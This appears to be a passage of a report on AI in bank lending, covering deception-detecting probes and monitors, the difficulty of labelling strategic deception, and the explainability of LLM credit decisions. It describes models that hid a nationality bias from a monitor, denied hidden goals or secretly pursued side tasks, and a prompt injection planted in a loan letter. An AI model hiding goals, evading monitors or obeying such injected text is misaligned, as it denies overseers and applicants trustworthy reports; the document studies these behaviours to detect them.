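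As with the text-based detectors, the usefulness of an alarm also depends on how common deception is. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are deceptive, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* its false positive rate. Then

share of alarms that are right = *s* × *p* ÷ [*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)]

Suppose a bank checks 10,000 memos, of which 100 are deceptive, with a detector as good as the AgentDecept probe for false statements.

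| False positive rate | Deceptive memos caught, of 100 | Honest memos flagged, of 9,900 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 99 | 16% |
| 2% | 57 | 198 | 22% |
| 5% | 100 | 495 | 17% |

At the 2% setting, about four alarms in five are false. The stricter setting raises that share slightly, because it removes a larger fraction of the true alarms than of the false ones. About 3.4% of all memos would have to be deceptive for half the alarms at the 2% setting to be correct.

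These numbers are an illustration, because the study counts false positives per turn and detections per run, and an honest run with many turns has many chances to set off a false alarm. The AUROC limits the share of honest runs that can do so, if Zhang and colleagues calculated it on whole runs, as the counts of 37 and 295 suggest. At the 2% setting, 43.2% of the deceptive runs score below the threshold, so every honest run above the threshold scores higher than all of them. An AUROC of 0.979 means that the honest run scores higher in only 2.1% of pairs of one honest and one deceptive run. At most 0.021 ÷ 0.432, or about 5%, of honest runs can therefore be above the threshold. In that worst case, about 11% of the bank's alarms would be right. The detection rate is uncertain too, since 21 detections in 37 deceptive runs are compatible with a true rate from about 41% to 71%.

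A bank could accept these odds if a flag only led to a second look. At 15 minutes each, checking 255 flagged memos would take about 64 hours and find 57 deceptive memos that might otherwise have reached an officer. The other 43 deceptive memos would go unflagged, so the bank could not assume that an unflagged memo was honest.

### The shortage of reliable labels

All these figures depend on the test outputs having been correctly labelled as honest or deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that nobody can yet do this reliably for the kind that matters most, strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Chughtai had helped to build the 2025 probe. The three authors see three obstacles to labelling strategic deception.

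Misleading behaviour can be a reflex rather than a plan. A stick insect misleads predators without planning to, and a dog may whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, whatever its owner believes. Smith and colleagues give an example from lending. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training data rewarded favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically. It may have planned to hide its bias from the monitor, or it may only have learned a habit of harsher wording, so it isn't clear whether a test of a deception detector should count its summaries as deceptive.

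**Role-play.** A model that treats a scenario as fiction may not be trying to deceive anyone. In one MASK scenario, a secret service agent who guards classified documents has to tell the president whether they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the president that they were, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. It very often guessed AI safety researchers when asked who would write such prompts, and seldom did so for prompts from real products.

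**Changed beliefs.** Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen. The prompt may have changed what the model represented as true, in which case "I am Qwen" was false but not a lie.

Wrong labels can make the worse of two detectors score higher. Suppose a test marks 100 outputs as deceptive, but 40 of them are role-play that the model treats as fiction. A perfect deception detector would flag only the other 60, so its measured detection rate would be 60%. A cruder detector that flags every kind of pretence would get 100%.

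Smith and colleagues argue that nobody could currently show that probes work on strategic deception, though they don't claim that probes will fail. This is a strong argument against using a probe score as evidence that a model isn't scheming. It matters less to a bank, which would want to find a biased summary whether it came from strategic deception or a learned tendency. Smith and colleagues accept that lesser forms of deception can do harm, but think developers can often measure and correct them using the model's behaviour alone.

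### Replies to the labelling argument

One response is to detect something easier to label than deception. The judge in AgentDecept compares an agent's report with what the agent had already observed and ignores intent. Other researchers look for statements that a model represents as false, whatever their purpose. Smith and colleagues object that this approach faces the same obstacles, because a false statement can also be a reflex, a line in a story or the result of a changed belief.

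Cooney and colleagues tried to produce better evidence of belief. They trained 13 models to hide something and kept only outputs in which the chain of thought clearly indicated that the model knew what it was hiding. One kind of model believed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form, which suggests that the belief affected more than its answers to direct questions.

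On these models, a probe built like the 2025 one did barely better than guessing. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it passed, was 0.52, compared with 0.85 on lies told on instruction and 0.50 for guessing. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but a threshold set on harmless chat was in the wrong place. A probe trained on answers to "did you lie?" had a higher balanced accuracy, 0.65. An LLM that read the chain of thought reached 0.82, but the researchers had selected for lies that show up in that text, which gave it an unfair advantage. Cooney and colleagues conclude that probes might help an audit but can't support a confident claim about what a model believes.

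Four months later, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reported much better results. The researchers assembled 163,016 labelled transcripts, half of them honest. In the other half, a model contradicts a well-known fact or something already in the conversation. An example would be a memo that calls the debts "modest" when the file puts repayments at 45% of income. Such lies are easy to label because the evidence is in the text. The researchers also built larger probes that combine activations from many tokens and six layers. After each output, they added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probes' scores with the answer filled in as "Yes" and as "No".

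Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on agents that secretly pursued a second task. Their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest LLM that read only the agent's actions. The gap was wider at a false positive rate of 1%, where the best probe on one large model flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the suspect steps than an LLM monitor. The researchers chose the thresholds for this comparison using the test data, so a firm that had to set one in advance would probably do somewhat worse. Performance was still improving with more training data when they ran out of it.

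They also tested lies that no reader could identify from the text. Two models denied having the same hidden goal in structurally identical transcripts, but only one had it. The probe separated true denials from false ones with an AUROC of 0.995. Across eight models with hidden goals, most of them from Cooney and colleagues, the probe did well on five, moderately on two and poorly on one. This is the best evidence so far that a probe can respond to more than the words in a transcript.

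The labels can still be disputed. The researchers kept only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged and honest denials that it had not flagged, which removes doubtful cases. One model had a hidden goal only when its instructions described the user as a business customer. When the instructions described a free user, the probe flagged just 2% of the model's denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't believe it has the goal in the free-user case. That may be right, but it makes it hard to say what result would have counted as a failure of the probe.

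A much simpler method worked about as well as the probe on the hidden goals. The researchers measured how much more likely the model was to admit the lie than to deny it when asked. The median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe. A bank should therefore try this method before paying for a probe.

### Probes in use

Hollinsworth and colleagues point to production systems that already use probes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes one of them, Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety rules. People can check for jailbreaks by reading the text, as they can for the personal data that probes find at Rakuten. No developer appears to have published results from running a deception probe on its customers' ordinary traffic.

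The main argument for using probes is their low cost. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that LLM monitors cost orders of magnitude more to run than probes in their tests, and they urge developers to put probes on any potentially dangerous model. They also warn that false positives may be a problem in real deployments. Adversarial pressure, such as training a model against a probe, can make the probe less reliable.

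A bank that rents its LLM would have to ask the supplier for such a service, or replay its memos through an open model and accept the limits of that method. A bank that runs its own model could do better by training a probe on loan memos, since probes work best on material like their training data. It might take 500 old files, have the model write a memo on each with instructions to misstate the debt in half of them, and hold back 100 files for testing. It should then add any false memos found in ordinary use, because lies the model is told to write may differ from those it writes without being told to.

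Even a good probe of this kind would miss the fault in the applicant's memo. Hollinsworth and colleagues aim to detect statements that a model believes to be false, and they exclude true statements that mislead. The memo is right that the applicant's income is uneven, but it never mentions the debt. If the model never represented the debt as its reason, a probe would have nothing to detect.

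## Whether a firm may rely on a model it cannot fully explain

A bank can edit the applicant's file and rerun the model to gather good evidence that debt caused the refusal, but it can't prove this. Some consumer advocates and researchers conclude that a bank shouldn't let such a model decide. Others would allow it if the model clearly outperforms the alternatives, or if the bank can find and fix the model's faults.

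### The argument from unfaithfulness

The case against reliance has four premises:

1. A lender owes a refused applicant the true reasons for the refusal.
2. Only a faithful explanation gives the true reasons.
3. No present method shows that an explanation of an LLM's output is faithful.
4. A lender should not decide by a method that leaves it unable to show that it gave the true reasons.

If all four hold, a lender should not let an LLM decide whom to refuse.

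Better Markets (2026), a US non-profit that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, takes nearly this position in a submission to Democrats in Congress. It would bar AI systems from underwriting unless they can produce a specific and accurate reason for each refusal. Banks would have to demonstrate this before deployment and could not use a model's complexity as a defence. Better Markets cites a CFPB report from early 2025, which it says found that AI credit models produced refusals that banks couldn't explain as the law requires.

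NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that in November a watchdog group called for a guaranteed explanation of every AI credit refusal and for independent audits of lending models. The group also faulted the OCC's new framework for ignoring the risk that models refuse creditworthy people without a clear reason. This criticism is slightly unfair, since the framework does warn about opacity, though only as a reason for stronger controls. Guaranteeing explanations would add less than it seems to, because ECOA already entitles refused applicants to specific reasons. The demand for proof before deployment would change much more.

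Few people dispute that lenders must give true reasons for refusals and other unfavourable decisions, and NCLC (2026) stresses that this duty applies whether or not the lender used AI. An argument based on this duty doesn't apply to an LLM that sorts the post or drafts a letter to a borrower whom the bank has approved.

### How much proof a reason needs

The third premise is true if "shows" means "proves". But Regulation B requires firms to give the principal reasons for a decision, and "debt was the main reason" can be true whatever else the model computed. A firm can support such a statement by running the model repeatedly on altered files, without tracing the rest of the computation.

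To rely on such evidence, a bank would have to test every file it refused. Before sending a notice, it would change the five main factors in its lending policy one at a time and run the model 20 times for each change. With 6,000 refusals a year, that comes to 600,000 calls. If no single change clearly reversed the recommendation, the bank could try combinations of changes, or have an officer decide the case from scratch without the memo.

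The tests cover only factors that somebody thought to test. Suppose the model refused the applicant because of both the debt and the poor spelling in the letter, and would have approved the application if either were fixed. The bank would find the debt and truthfully name it, but would miss the spelling if nobody thought to test for it. The argument is therefore strong against a bank that copies the memo's reason or acts on an untested memo, and weaker against one that tests every refusal.

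### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that firms should use readable models from the start, because trying to explain opaque ones afterwards is likely to perpetuate bad practices. One reason to agree is that a readable explanation matching the opaque model for every applicant would itself be a readable model, so the firm could use it instead. If the explanation doesn't always match, some applicants will get a false reason, and the firm may not know which ones.

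*How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) points out that decision trees, rule lists and models that add up separate effects can become unreadable as they grow. A loan officer could inspect a scorecard with 60 factors, but could not keep it all in mind. The bank could still give the applicant an exact list of points, so a model's size makes the supervisor's overview harder to achieve but has less effect on the notice to an individual applicant.

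A factor that is easy to understand can also be unfair. Better Markets describes a $2.5 million settlement in July 2025 between the Massachusetts attorney general and Earnest, a student-loan company. Earnest's AI underwriting model used default rates at applicants' colleges, which penalised graduates of historically Black colleges, including some with strong credit scores. According to Better Markets, comparing outcomes between groups exposed the problem, and a bank would need such comparisons for a scorecard as much as for an LLM.

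### What readable models cost in accuracy

Critics of Rudin usually object that simple models predict less accurately, so lenders make more bad loans and refuse more people who would have repaid. FinRegLab (2026), a US research group, lists predicting defaults better and serving overlooked customers among the benefits of machine learning in lending.

The credit data partly support this. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark in which Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 classifiers on several credit datasets. Ensembles, which combine many models, gained a consistent 3 to 5 points of AUC (also called AUROC). With a gain of 4 points, a lender would correctly rank about four more of every 100 random pairs of one good and one bad borrower. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, the advantage over readable models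 is large enough that lenders won't give it up.

Other researchers have narrowed the accuracy gap between opaque and readable models. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) first trains an opaque model, uses post hoc methods to find its most important factors, and then trains readable models on those factors alone. It reports that the resulting models are transparent and accurate. Outside lending, *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes 16 biopharmaceutical tasks on which readable models lost only a little accuracy, and a public policy study that found no direct trade-off. The accuracy a lender gives up therefore depends on the data and on how hard the lender looks for a good readable model.

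The evidence for LLMs as judges of credit is much worse than the evidence for ensembles. In the LendingClub test by AlMarri and colleagues, the best LLM ranked borrowers less accurately than a conventional model. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026), an LLM judged applicants for home equity credit directly from their records and did no better than chance. Half of the applicants were bad risks, but the LLM classified 81% as bad, so it must have misjudged at least 31 of every 50 good ones. A bank that switched from a scorecard to such a model could lose both explainability and accuracy.

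These tests used tables of figures, where an LLM has little advantage, and AlMarri's models were small. A leading model from late 2026 that reads the whole file might do better. A bank that believes this should demonstrate it on its own past loans.

Some of the benefit that lenders credit to AI also comes from using more data. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) gives the example of a self-employed worker with uneven pay who keeps a cash reserve and meets every bill. A traditional model might mark this person down, while an AI model could detect their financial resilience. But according to the article, such a model may first turn a year of account activity into a few measures, such as average income, how much it fluctuates and how often the account is overdrawn. A scorecard could use the same measures.

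### Waivers for clearly better models

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reject the fourth premise. They would let a supervisor waive part of its explainability standards for a complex model that performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. A ban, they argue, could stop banks and insurers from using tools that manage risk better and serve customers better. The firm would first have to justify the complex model, for example by comparing it with simpler challengers in a variety of scenarios. The waiver would apply only if the gap in explainability was limited, and the firm would need safeguards:

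- **Repeat testing,** partly by outsiders, would check that outputs stay consistent under varying conditions.
- **Monitoring** would continue for as long as the firm used the model, and the firm would have to be ready to stop using it quickly.
- **Circuit breakers** would halt the model automatically in extreme or unexpected situations. In the loan case, one might stop the memos if the refusal rate jumped from 30% to 45% in a week.
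- **Output floors** would apply to models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold. If the standard method required $10 million and the floor was 80%, the model could not bring the requirement below $8 million.

The loan memo would probably not qualify, because nobody has shown that LLMs judge loans clearly better than simpler models do, and LLMs are much harder to explain. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves think that firms may have to limit LLMs to low-risk activities. Their proposal is much better suited to an ensemble trained on loan records.

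A supervisor also cannot waive the applicant's rights. It can relax its own expectations about validation and documentation, but ECOA would still require the bank to state the actual reasons, and none of these safeguards provides them.

### Explanations that help a bank fix faults

Hsu, the former acting head of the OCC, wants regulators to ask whether a bank can observe enough of a system to diagnose and fix a failure, instead of whether the bank understands the model. Besides breaking tasks into fixed prompts, Hsu recommends "agentic tracing", which records a system's decisions, intermediate results, and exchanges between agents and tools. In the loan case, a trace would show that the summary left out the twelve-month contract. Staff could then correct the prompt that produced the summary without knowing anything about the model's activations.

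This is a sensible way to manage faults that somebody notices. An applicant's complaint may reveal an overlooked contract. But if debt caused a refusal and the stated reason is "unstable income", that doesn't look like a fault, so nobody would open the trace. Hsu's example of a money-laundering check has the same weakness. One of its prompts has the model score the risk and list the top five drivers with percentage weights, and those weights would be the model's own account of its reasons.

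Hsu acknowledges that a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful and that traces can be incomplete. Chains of prompts can become brittle at scale and are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text in a document acts as an instruction to the model. For example, an applicant's letter could contain a hidden line telling the model to recommend approval.

His proposal is about how regulators should supervise models and barely covers what a bank should tell a customer. A customer can act on a target debt figure but not on a trace.

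### Loan officers' own reasons

Banks have always relied on decision-makers whose reasoning nobody can inspect. A loan officer who writes "unstable income" may have reacted instead to the applicant's debt or the tone of the letter, and may not know it. If a bank can't rely on an LLM because its stated reasons can't be proven to be the real ones, the same objection seems to apply to the officer.

There seems to be little direct evidence on how often loan officers' stated reasons are their real ones. But no human lender could prove that they are, so the comparison with loan officers still counts against any version of the argument that demands such proof. It doesn't show that an LLM is as good as a loan officer, because the two differ in ways that matter here.

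An LLM is easier to test than an officer. The bank can run the same file 200 times with one fact changed, whereas an officer would remember the file after the first or second time. But an LLM's quirks affect more files. If 40 officers handle 20,000 files a year, a prejudice peculiar to one of them affects about 500 files, while a prejudice in the model affects all 20,000. Several banks may also rent the same model. Better Markets quotes a warning from the Federal Reserve about a "monoculture of models", in which institutions all depend on the same suppliers. One bank after another could then turn down an applicant for a reason that none of them knows.

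A bank has less excuse for not testing the reasons an LLM gives than for not testing the reasons its officers give, and testing the LLM's reasons can prevent more harm.

### Human review as a safeguard

Many firms would respond to this argument by having a person make the decision, so that they could give that person's reasons. But experiments cast doubt on how independent of the model that person's judgment would be.

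*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which seeing a model's score didn't make people's decisions more accurate. In some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions, because they anchored on the score. The same work cites a 1999 study of flight crews, who followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and a 2020 study of dermatologists, who became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

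Human review works better when the file contains a right answer. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who checked court papers in debt cases. On the date of the last payment, unassisted reviewers were right 78% of the time, while the AI alone and the reviewers who used it were each right 87% or 88% of the time. Assisted reviewers did at least as well as unassisted ones on all seven kinds of check, though they had a slight tendency to accept the AI's mistakes. A loan officer can similarly check the memo's income figure against the statements, but the file has no right answer to whether uneven income justifies a refusal.

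A bank could try to make loan officers more careful by flagging the cases in which the model is uncertain. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines how a lender might respond to such a flag. The lender may still follow the model's prediction, carrying any bias in it into the decision. Or the lender may override a favourable prediction and refuse the loan, which the paper describes as the most troubling case for discrimination.

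Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, whose doubts about human review Alexander reported in May 2026, put more weight on overall accountability. Better Markets also faults the OCC's framework for omitting the principle that a bank's board and senior managers are ultimately responsible for its risks. An accountable executive, unlike an officer reviewing a queue of memos, can change the prompt or withdraw the system. But an applicant who knows whom to blame still hasn't been given a reason for the refusal.

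A bank can measure how much its officers add by having them record a decision on, say, 500 files before they see the memo and another afterwards. If 60 decisions change from approval to refusal, the memo probably influenced those refusals, and the bank would have to find out what determined the memo's content. In the other refusals, the officer had already decided to refuse based on the file alone and can give reasons as usual. Having officers decide first in every case would take more time, but it would remove most of the problem.

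### An LLM that extracts facts and a scorecard that decides

The bank could also avoid the dilemma by using the LLM only to turn each application into a set of simple facts, and leaving the prediction to a model that people can read. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, an LLM develops ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant's revolving debt is above a certain level, and answers them for each applicant. The prediction then comes from logistic regression, a simple formula that gives each answer a fixed weight. Anyone can read the questions, the answers and the weights. Developing the questions takes about 5,000 LLM calls, and answering them for a new applicant takes one. The paper says that the resulting explanations suit the notices that ECOA requires, but that establishing their legal validity would take audits for fairness and hidden proxies.

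In the loan case, the bank could keep its scorecard and add a question, worth 15 points, about whether the applicant has a contract for at least twelve more months. The LLM finds the contract in the letter, and the applicant's total rises from 47 to 62, above the pass mark of 60. The bank can then count a fact that an ordinary scorecard would have missed, and the decision is as explainable as before.

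If the LLM overlooks that line, the total stays at 47 and the bank refuses the loan. A notice giving debt as the main reason would describe the scorecard accurately, but the applicant would not learn that the bank had missed the contract. The bank should therefore send the LLM's answers along with the reasons. The applicant could then prove that the LLM missed the line, even though nobody could explain why.

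The wording of the questions matters a great deal. Anyone can check the answer to "In how many of the last six months did the applicant receive at least $2,000?" But to answer "Is the applicant's income stable?", the LLM has to make the same judgement that caused the trouble in the memo, and the scorecard then turns that judgement into a number. The bank could say that the applicant lost 15 points for unstable income, but it still wouldn't know why the model judged the income unstable.

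Fixed questions also leave out whatever the bank didn't anticipate, such as a remark in the letter that the applicant's only client is about to close. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* describes a compromise in which a lender adds a more complex component to a readable model. A bank could let the LLM read the whole file and adjust the score by up to 5 points either way. With a score of 47, the applicant could reach 52 at most, so the bank would refuse the loan regardless of the LLM's adjustment, and the scorecard would supply the true reasons. The LLM could change the decision only for scores from 55 to 64. The bank could limit its altered-file tests to the applicants it refused in that range.
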